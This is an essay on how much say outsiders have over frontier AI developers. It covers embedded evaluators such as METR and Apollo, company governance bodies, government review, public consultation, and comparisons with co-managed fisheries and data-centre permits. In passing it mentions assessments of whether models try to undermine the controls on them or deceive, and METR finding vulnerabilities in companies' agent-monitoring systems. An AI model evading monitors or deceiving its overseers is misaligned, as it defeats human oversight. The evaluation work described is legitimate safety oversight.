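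Canada's 2019 law did roughly this. It kept the four boards and the shares of board seats set by treaty, including those of the Tłı̨chǫ. It also made the system stricter by reviving parts of the 2014 law that the dispute had held up. Developers now need certificates with enforceable conditions. The government can create fines for breaking the rules and order studies of how several projects together affect a region.

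A clause that allows change has to be precise, because the stronger party may later use it for something the others never intended. Canada relied on section 22.4.1 of its treaty with the Tłı̨chǫ, which provides for a larger board, to defend abolishing the regional board. The treaty did not specify whether the two boards could coexist or whether the Tłı̨chǫ had to agree to the replacement, so the parties spent years in dispute.

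## What say do outsiders have over AI developers now?

Outsiders can see more of what happens inside the leading AI companies than they could a year ago, but very few can stop any of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have let independent evaluators into their offices, and each answers to a body that is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Governments have begun to examine models before release, and several companies have asked the public how their models should behave.

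### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who gets employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems or internal data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026 and compared the evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work.

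Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything it knows about its models, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

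These terms are much better than the ones METR had worked under before. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. An older agreement let Anthropic veto publication of a review of its risk report that came out on 20 October. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

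### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's largest assessment so far shows what outsiders can achieve with a right to information but no power to decide. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because, if AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, models may improve faster than anyone can test them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

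The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one scale. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It called both judgments very uncertain.

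METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without access to the private report.

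METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and report whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

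Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular one served. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

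The public learned the verdict and roughly how large the gap in the evidence was, and has to trust METR for the rest. This is better than having to trust Anthropic, but it is less than the Nunavik wildlife board gets from a minister, who must give the board reasons it can respond to.

METR had no power to make Anthropic slow down, and it is hard to know whether its assessment changed anything inside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected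 from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR may have had some influence, but Anthropic could have reached the same view by itself.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, set out narrower access for four named assessors, each with its own task.

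| Assessor | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the facts independently |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | The first phase covers only that run |
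| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |

The terms on which outsiders work with AI developers vary widely. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and can explain publicly what limited its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

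Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can look at the reasoning that models write before they answer, records of earlier tests, and one or more unreleased models. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

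The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap because a developer's own staff and software may use its most capable model for months before the public can, and some of the worst failures could happen in that period. However, Transluce will give all its findings, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company, and can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

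Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Alaskan whaling captains did the same for scientists counting bowhead whales.

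OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise, and he seems right on both points.

### How independent are the evaluators?

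One weakness in Amodei's comparison with banking is that a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

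METR's funding is more encouraging. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It depends much less on AI companies' money than the Alaskan citizens' council does on its oil company's. But the council has a contract for as long as the oil flows, and METR has nothing similar to protect its access.

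METR has also criticised its hosts. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. METR also found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish any of this. As with the Alaskan council, though, readers can't tell from the published record which questions an evaluator avoided to keep its access.

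Some of the other evaluators have closer business ties. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea. Accenture announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but Anthropic itself judges who meets that rule.

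### Who can stop a release inside the company?

In both companies, management decides on releases, and a board can overrule management. The bodies that choose or supervise the directors therefore matter more than the evaluators for stopping a release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They don't approve individual models. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls the Trust a promising early step, but adds that its ability to withstand shareholder pressure is untested. That pressure may grow if Anthropic's shares start trading publicly.

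The Trust may have gained a little influence over evaluation. An April 2026 change to Anthropic's safety policy gave the company's "independent governance body", presumably the Trust, a bigger role in external review, according to Signal and Syntax.

Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had weakened the same policy in a more important way. It dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones to set the pace. The argument may be correct, but the commitment lasted only as long as Anthropic thought it wise, and ending it required no outsider's consent. In November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

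OpenAI's structure has more outside protection. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company that builds and sells the models. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. Under one of them, directors may consider only the company's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders, on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, considers this concession the most important.

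In day-to-day decisions under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a new model, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. It can also halt a release, according to a November 2025 Associated Press profile of its chair, Zico Kolter.

Of the bodies described so far, the committee has the strongest power to stop a model. But its members come from the Foundation's board, and the people a bad release might harm choose none of them. If the committee never objected to a release, those people couldn't appeal. They could complain to the two attorneys general, who would decide whether to act.

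### What governments can do

In the United States, most of the government's formal arrangements with developers are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before the standards are settled.

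The government can stop a frontier model, even though companies' cooperation is nominally voluntary. A June executive order called for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of another model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the government was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, so the public knows less about these decisions than about METR's.

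The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders a formal role, but only as advisers. It sets up an advisory forum with members from industry, small firms, civil society and universities, which can give opinions to the European Commission. A separate panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if a general-purpose model seems to pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate, and ultimately restrict the model or order its withdrawal. Both bodies belong at the consulted level of the five-level scale, but the scientists' alert is more useful than ordinary advice because it can start a formal process.

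Such laws already influence what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its safety practices fit the EU's code of practice and a California law on frontier AI.

Three major proposals before the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

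| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because its evaluators would work for an authority that could act on what they found. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. A hospital that lost its records to an AI-assisted attack might then have a better claim for damages, but it would still have had no part in the decision to release the model. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time when METR thinks one company made about two years of progress in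 the last year.

### Asking the public

AI companies have also consulted the public directly, mostly since 2023. The best-documented experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. It worked in four steps:

1. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI model's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals.
2. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a written "constitution".
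3. They trained an experimental model on it.
4. They compared this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias. So public input can change a model, at least in an experiment, but it had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the old list of principles with a new constitution.

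In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It then formed a team to continue the work. In August 2025, it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and had changed parts of it in response. OpenAI chose which suggestions to adopt. Still, anyone can compare the text before and after, which is better evidence of influence than most consultations provide. It is harder to tell whether the edits changed how the models behave.

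Meta has held community forums with Stanford University. In 2023, more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, asked experts questions, and answered the same survey before and after. The surveys show how the discussion changed participants' opinions, but not whether participants influenced Meta's products.

### Can consultation do harm?

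A common criticism of these exercises, known as "participation washing", is that they make a company's decisions look legitimate without giving anyone else power over them. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 projects that invited people to take part in designing or overseeing AI. The vast majority only consulted particular communities on narrow details. Most of this involvement came early, during design and data collection. Control then went back to whoever had built or commissioned the system, and the company could cite the consultation as a reason to deploy it.

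The same worry applies to evaluators. Gyges finds the claim that METR is a real check on Anthropic so implausible that it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. If legislators believe embedded evaluators have the problem under control, they may be less inclined to create a regulator.

Consultation has still changed some of the rules that companies give their models, though the changes were small. Binding participation is also slow and expensive, according to the OECD essay, which draws on a project in Malawi where travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. Some outsiders are also careful not to overstate what they do. Transluce, for example, says embedded assessment "cannot supplant" other forms of transparency and accountability.

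Evaluators do not appear to have made regulation less likely so far, either. After METR's November assessment, some people in the field called for new rules against AI that builds better AI, according to NPR. An evaluator that publishes alarming findings gives legislators a reason to act, as the Alaskan council did when it wrote to Congress. The criticism is more convincing for consultations about how a chatbot should talk, because they can give the impression of public control while the company alone decides what to build and when to release it.

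### Does anyone affected have a binding vote?

No frontier developer appears to give the people affected by its models a binding vote on whether to release a model, and none of the laws and proposals described here would require such a vote. The table shows what say affected people have under the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Can it stop a release? | Who can end or change it? | Affected people are |
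|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Staff of a nonprofit | No | Anthropic | Informed |
| OpenAI's assessors | Staff of four outside organisations | No | OpenAI, and the pilots expire | Informed |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who pick their successors | Only through the directors it chooses | A large majority of stockholders | Not involved |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Members of the Foundation's board | Yes | OpenAI, within its agreements with two states | Not involved |
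| EU advisory forum | Industry, civil society and academics | No | EU legislators | Consulted |
| Company consultations | Members of the public | No | The company | Consulted |

Outsiders have binding power over some narrower decisions about AI. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This is close to joint consent, and it covers many AI systems in workplaces. But it applies only to how an employer uses a product, so the council can't stop the developer from releasing it. Residents can sometimes block a data centre, but that doesn't give them power to block the model that would have run there.

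The Malawi project comes closer to giving outsiders a say in the decision itself. Researchers from New York University and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises, and they intend community councils to oversee its data, updates and deployment. The OECD essay describes this and similar work as early experiments. The system is also small and has easily identified users, unlike a model that hundreds of millions of people may use.

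The Collective Intelligence Project has proposed ways to bring outsiders into the governance of frontier developers. A rotating council of experts and members of the public could consider a company's most contentious questions. It might hold a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, and its decisions "may or may not be binding". Committees of workers could take part in decisions that managers now make alone, though the organization acknowledges that workers may lack information and may stand to make a great deal of money from a release.

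Its strongest idea is a golden share, a special share that would let an outside organisation stop the company from violating its mission in specified ways. If the organisation represented affected people, the share would give them a veto over some releases, which is the joint-consent level of the scale. The proposal doesn't specify who would choose that organisation, and it depends on companies agreeing to give up some of their own power.

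## Where does the comparison with AI developers fail?

Frontier developers may have kept affected people out of release decisions only because nobody has forced them to do otherwise. But AI may differ from fish and forests in ways that would make a shared board unworkable. Advocates of sharing power over AI tend to think these differences are manageable.

### The case for sharing power over AI

*Harvard Law Review* published one such argument in 2025, in a chapter called *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*. It reasons that people should help to make the policies that affect them, and that AI will affect everyone. It describes co-governance by three features:

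1. The public holds part of the authority to decide.
2. The public has some power over what is on the agenda.
3. People meet regularly for months or years, and not just once.

Few of the public consultations that AI companies have run would qualify as co-governance. According to the chapter, the benefits of co-governance "aren't limited by geography or population size". It cites New York City's use of co-governance and a proposal to govern the internet in a similar way. But New York has a single city government, and the internet proposal is not evidence that the idea works.

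The chapter's three main examples are participatory budgeting, rural development and elder care. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, residents decided how to spend more than 10 percent of the city's budget, and over 14,000 of its 1.3 million people took part each year. The US Rural Partners Network employs local staff to help rural communities get federal support. After a flood in Kentucky, one staff member worked to raise the limit on aid for people who had lost their homes. In England, voluntary groups provided care for older people and lobbied for better regulation.

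Only Porto Alegre clearly has the first feature, and even there the city's legislature had to approve the residents' choices. Helping flood victims get grants is valuable but gives them no authority over the grants. In each example, a government shares power over its own money or services with its residents. None involves a private company whose product could harm people in other countries. The moral argument for including affected people doesn't depend on these examples, but the claim about scale does, and they give it little support. The chapter says its account of how AI co-governance would work is not exhaustive.

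*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts shared AI projects by which of Ostrom's eight principles they follow and which of five resources they manage: data, computing power, models, energy, and shared knowledge such as benchmarks and software tools. It identifies ten recurring types, including data cooperatives and public supercomputers. One of its best examples is BLOOM, a large language model that an open group of researchers built on a publicly funded supercomputer. The field is weakest at matching penalties to the seriousness of the offence, because most groups can only expel a member who breaks the rules. These ratings are Garrido-Merchán's judgments, not measurements.

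The taxonomy shows that people already manage some AI resources together, but mostly ones that they built, contributed or received public money for. The paper's definition excludes resources under one company's sole control, which is the usual position of a frontier model. Garrido-Merchán argues that all five resources resemble a commons because overuse or neglect can degrade them. This is convincing for electricity and computing power. For model weights, the argument relies mainly on the developer's power to restrict access, which is a different problem from depletion.

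### Five premises

The argument from co-management is that shared boards have given people real influence over wildlife and land, so similar boards could give people influence over AI. It depends on five premises:

1. Someone can identify the affected people and represent them.
2. The other side needs their cooperation, which gives them leverage.
3. Decisions recur, and people can correct mistakes.
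4. The parties can share the facts safely.
5. The organisation under oversight can't easily leave, and rivals can't easily undercut it.

Many successful fisheries don't fully meet these conditions, so AI wouldn't have to either. Whether co-management could work for AI depends on how far short it falls and whether anything could make up the difference.

### Who speaks for everyone?

A landing site on Lake Victoria could register its fishers and hold an election. Even in a small fishery, though, it can be hard to say who belongs, as the exclusion of women and the disputes over mixed marriages showed. Deciding who should have a say over an AI developer would probably be harder, because a frontier model could affect people on every continent, including many who have never used it.

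Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much affected communities can shape a general-purpose model. They reviewed projects in which outsiders rate a model's answers, vote on rules for its behaviour, or attack it to find weaknesses. Most only let participants comment or discuss particular design choices. One reason is that companies control the models. Another is that developers want a model to work for every purpose, so participants have to discuss abstractions. A teacher may know a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in the classroom, but that knowledge is less useful for deciding whether a model should value "being respectful" over "conveying clear intentions".

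Abstraction is a less serious problem for high-stakes releases, because a board can ask a narrower question, such as whether a model would help an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's computers. Hospital staff could help answer that question, but the problem of company control remains.

Suresh and colleagues propose a middle layer, the "subfloor", where people in one field develop shared rules, data and audits. In a hypothetical example, patient groups collect speech in different dialects and accents to improve a tool that transcribes medical appointments. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use the tool. This would give people more say over how their own clinic uses AI, but it wouldn't protect the clinic from a criminal who used the same model to attack it. The health sector would need a say in the model's release to get that protection. The middle layer could still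 help by creating organisations that can choose a representative.

There are at least four ways to choose people to speak for a worldwide public.

| Representatives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates from organised groups, such as unions or patients' associations | Members can instruct and replace their delegate | People without an organisation have no delegate, and someone has to decide which groups count |
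| Randomly selected people | Ordinary people can take part without campaigning or belonging to a group | No worldwide register exists to draw from, and nobody can vote the members out |
| Elected officials | Voters can remove them, and they can change the law | People in other countries have no vote |
| Sector bodies, such as hospital associations | They understand how a failure would harm their field | They may put institutions ahead of patients or customers |

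Random selection has the most developed procedure. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies that could consent to the use of people's data, describes how it usually works. Organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and hold a lottery among those who accept. In a large assembly, about 100 people deliberate for around 20 days. That is about twice as long as METR had to test one of Anthropic's models before its release, so an assembly would be better suited to setting general rules than to judging each model. People who accept may also differ from those who don't, and a worldwide assembly would need many interpreters.

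*Habermolt* (2026) describes a basic trade-off in representation, which lets large groups make decisions but means that those decisions are made "for" people and not "by" them. Citizens' assemblies only partly solve this. *Habermolt* reports on a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, which could in principle let millions take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tested a similar idea with 746 people, who helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways: deliberating with AI agents themselves, having an agent represent them, and giving their views to a single AI system that reasoned alone.

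AI agents that argue on people's behalf could greatly reduce the time and effort that participation takes. But people would need a way to check that their agent argued as they would have. There would also be a conflict of interest if the agents ran on a model from the company whose release they were discussing.

Co-management boards have never represented everyone, which is the best reply to the objection that a board for AI developers could not do so. The Nunavik board includes Inuit and government appointees, but nobody chosen by the many people elsewhere who care about polar bears. A board of hospitals, consumer groups and randomly selected citizens could likewise improve a release decision without representing everyone. For high-stakes releases, organised groups and sector bodies seem the most practical starting point, because they can follow a technical dispute for years and replace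 a delegate who performs badly. But most are national, and people in poorer countries would probably have the least say.

### Why would a developer need their cooperation?

A fisheries department needs fishers because it can't watch every boat and fishers know things its scientists don't. Others, such as the Cree and the Washington tribes, got their leverage from the law.

A hospital that isn't an AI developer's customer has nothing comparable to withhold. According to Suresh and colleagues, a company would have little reason to share control voluntarily, because its first duty is to its shareholders and community advisory boards could expose it to public criticism. Large technology firms have also insisted that they aren't liable for what individual users do with their products.

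But developers do depend on other people. They need staff, customers, training data, electricity and chips. A single writer may not be able to afford a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted work, but Suresh and colleagues suggest that media workers could negotiate through their union. Computing power could also give people leverage. According to research that Garrido-Merchán cites, it is easy to detect, measure and withhold, and only a few firms control the production of advanced chips.

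The people with this leverage are often not the people at risk. A union might settle for payment, and a government might use its control over chips to help its own companies. Affected people would usually need a law giving them rights against the developer. The strongest co-management boards also rest on legal rights, but those rights usually came from treaties or from long use of a particular place, and the worldwide public has no similar claim on an AI model.

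### Can people correct a mistake?

Fisheries managers can usually correct a catch limit the following year, although a collapsed stock may take decades to recover.

AI developers make release decisions often, sometimes within weeks of each other, so a board would gain experience quickly but have trouble keeping up. Nearly five years passed between the environment minister's request for polar bear limits in Nunavik and her final decision. An AI board that took even five months might be judging a model the developer had already replaced.

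A company can limit further harm from a mistake by withdrawing a model from its own servers. But it can't recall weights it has published, and removing their safeguards can be cheap. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites an estimate that stripping the safeguards from the biggest version of a model cost about $200. Training Meta's Llama 2, by comparison, cost an estimated $20 million.

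The chapter also presents open models as the more democratic kind of AI because outsiders can study and change them. This is a real benefit, and in 2024 some researchers found little evidence that open weights had added much to the most commonly cited dangers. But models have become far more capable since then, so that finding is weak evidence about today's frontier models. Open weights also create a problem for shared governance that the chapter doesn't resolve. Once weights are published, many people can control their own copies but no one can reverse the release, so the public could share in that decision only once.

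Internal deployment may begin without any announcement, leaving no obvious moment for a board to vote. A fisheries board would have the same problem if boats could start fishing unseen before the season opened.

The best reply is to divide a release into stages. A developer could first use the model internally, then give it to a few customers, then offer it to the public, and publish the weights last, if at all. A board could review the evidence between stages, much as a fisheries council reviews last year's catch. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public should be able to report problems together after a release, and argues that democratic consent includes the ability to revoke it. Such reports would work well for common problems, such as bad medical advice, but would be much less useful for a rare, catastrophic attack, because the first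 report might come after the damage.

Staging therefore largely meets the third premise for models on a company's servers, provided that the board also learns about internal use. It can't do so for published weights, because the board would have to make the right decision before the release.

### Can the parties share the facts?

Evidence about a frontier model can be harder to share than evidence about wildlife. It may include instructions for getting past the model's safeguards, or research methods that would help a rival. Anthropic gave the risk of helping rivals as a reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. Wildlife boards also handle some sensitive facts, such as the location of sacred places, but they can hold most of their arguments in public because facts like the number of bowhead whales don't endanger anyone.

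A developer could show such evidence to a few board members who had agreed to keep it secret. Those members could then make an informed decision, but they couldn't fully explain it to the people they represented. A hospital association, for example, might have to trust its delegate's word that a model was safe, with no way to tell whether the delegate had been careful or had grown friendly with the company.

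Still, much of what a board needs to know isn't dangerous to publish. The board could usually disclose which tests the developer ran, how long they took, what result would have blocked the release and whether the model passed. Developers are also secretive about matters other than security. Garrido-Merchán cites a transparency index in which they scored worst on their training data, the workers who prepared it and the computing power they used. Some of those details could help competitors, but others would mainly help outsiders to criticise the company. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which reason for secrecy applied.

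### Can the developer leave?

A mining company can't move its diamond deposits, and an oil terminal has to be near its pipeline. Fishing boats are more mobile, and fishers who obey a closure may lose their catch to outsiders who don't, as happened in the reef communities without patrol boats.

AI developers can relocate more easily than mines can. They can run a model in one country for customers in another, or transfer some of their research abroad. Competition may be a bigger problem for shared governance. If a board delayed one company's model by six months, another could release something similar in the meantime, and the public might be no safer. Anthropic made a related argument when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

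In one respect, competition should be easier to manage in AI than in a fishery, because there are only a few frontier developers, while a large lake may have thousands of boats. A country with a large market can also apply its rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does. Governments have already limited competition over resources that cross borders, such as Pacific bluefin tuna.

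*AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) concludes that purely national or company-led oversight isn't enough for frontier AI. It calls for shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before deployment and independent audits. These would reduce the advantage of leaving, but only if the main AI countries took part, and countries have more reason to compete over AI than over tuna. Without an agreement among them, a board attached to one company could probably demand better tests or short delays. A long delay would be much harder to sustain, even if the board had the formal power to order one.

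### Data centres are different

Data centres meet several premises of co-management that AI models don't. The people who live nearby are easy to identify, the building can't move once built, and the company needs permission to build it. Walker (2026), in *Powering Progress*, reports that US data centre capacity could more than triple by 2035, to 194 gigawatts. Companies would need many more permits to build that capacity.

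Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, examined 42 local measures on data centres in 24 states, 33 of them from 2026. Fourteen were temporary bans and 23 were zoning rules. The most common concerns were noise, water use and higher electricity or water bills. In the November elections, 41 measures in ten states concerned data centres, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

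| Place | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Late 2025 | Developers agreed to pay $20 million, half to a foundation and half to a clean energy fund |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April 2026 | Voters gained the right to approve or reject tax incentives for data centres |
| Monterey Park, California | June 2026 | 86 percent of voters supported a permanent ban |
| New York State | July 2026 | The governor paused permits across the state |
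| Piqua, Ohio, and four other Ohio communities | November 2026 | Voters approved outright bans |

On the five-level scale, a binding local vote gives residents the final decision, but residents don't always get a vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, they wanted a referendum to cancel a 2,614-acre zone for data centres. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it, ruling that zoning ordinances aren't subject to referendums and that the question was also unclear.

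The county then negotiated with Catellus, the site's main developer. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026) says the deal also requires Catellus to take significant sustainability measures. The deal includes a $30 million elementary school and a system for reusing water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*. The residents who wanted to stop the project got a chance to comment on the terms instead.

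A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money or other help to the people near a project. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) explains that such agreements are enforceable. This makes them stronger than a company's voluntary promise. But AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* points out that each agreement covers only one project, and that a few residents may weaken the opposition by making a deal without everyone else's consent. It argues that legislation is much better.

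Community funds can also be less generous than they look. In a simple example from the Federation of American Scientists, a tax break saves the developer $90 a year for ten years, so the community fund would have to receive at least $900 for the local government to break even. The federation also had to use public records requests to obtain most of the ten agreements it studied, partly because of confidentiality agreements. This secrecy makes it harder for residents to judge an agreement or learn from what another town obtained.

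### Could a building permit make a model safer?

In principle, a town could refuse a data centre unless the companies using it agreed to independent safety tests. IHRB attributes both the opposition to data centres and the unease about frontier models to the same failure to share power. But it recommends benefit agreements for local problems and international coordination for frontier models, and there are good reasons to treat the two separately.

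The company that signs the agreement may not develop AI at all. Catellus is building a campus, so its promise about model safety would mean little unless it also bound future tenants. US law also limits what a town can ask for, because courts generally require the conditions on a building permit to relate to the project's own effects, such as traffic or water use. A condition about a model's effect on a hospital in another country would be hard to justify under that rule.

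Even if the law allowed it, a town would have little reason to use its leverage to demand safety tests. A safer model would benefit people everywhere, most of whom would have given up nothing for it, while a new school will benefit Frederick County's own children. Each town would do better to take the school and hope that another town asked for the tests. If one town did insist on them, the company could often train or run the model in a data centre elsewhere.

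State governments are in a stronger position because they control more sites and can offer larger rewards. Pennsylvania's governor recently made some tax incentives for data centres depend on information about energy costs, jobs, environmental protection and dealings with the community. As a further condition, a state could require any frontier developer using the site to accept independent evaluation of its models. This might face fewer legal objections than a condition on a permit, because the company could refuse the tax break. It would have the most effect if several states with plenty of land and electricity adopted the same requirement, since a developer could otherwise choose a state without it.

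## What would a shared board for high-stakes AI releases look like?

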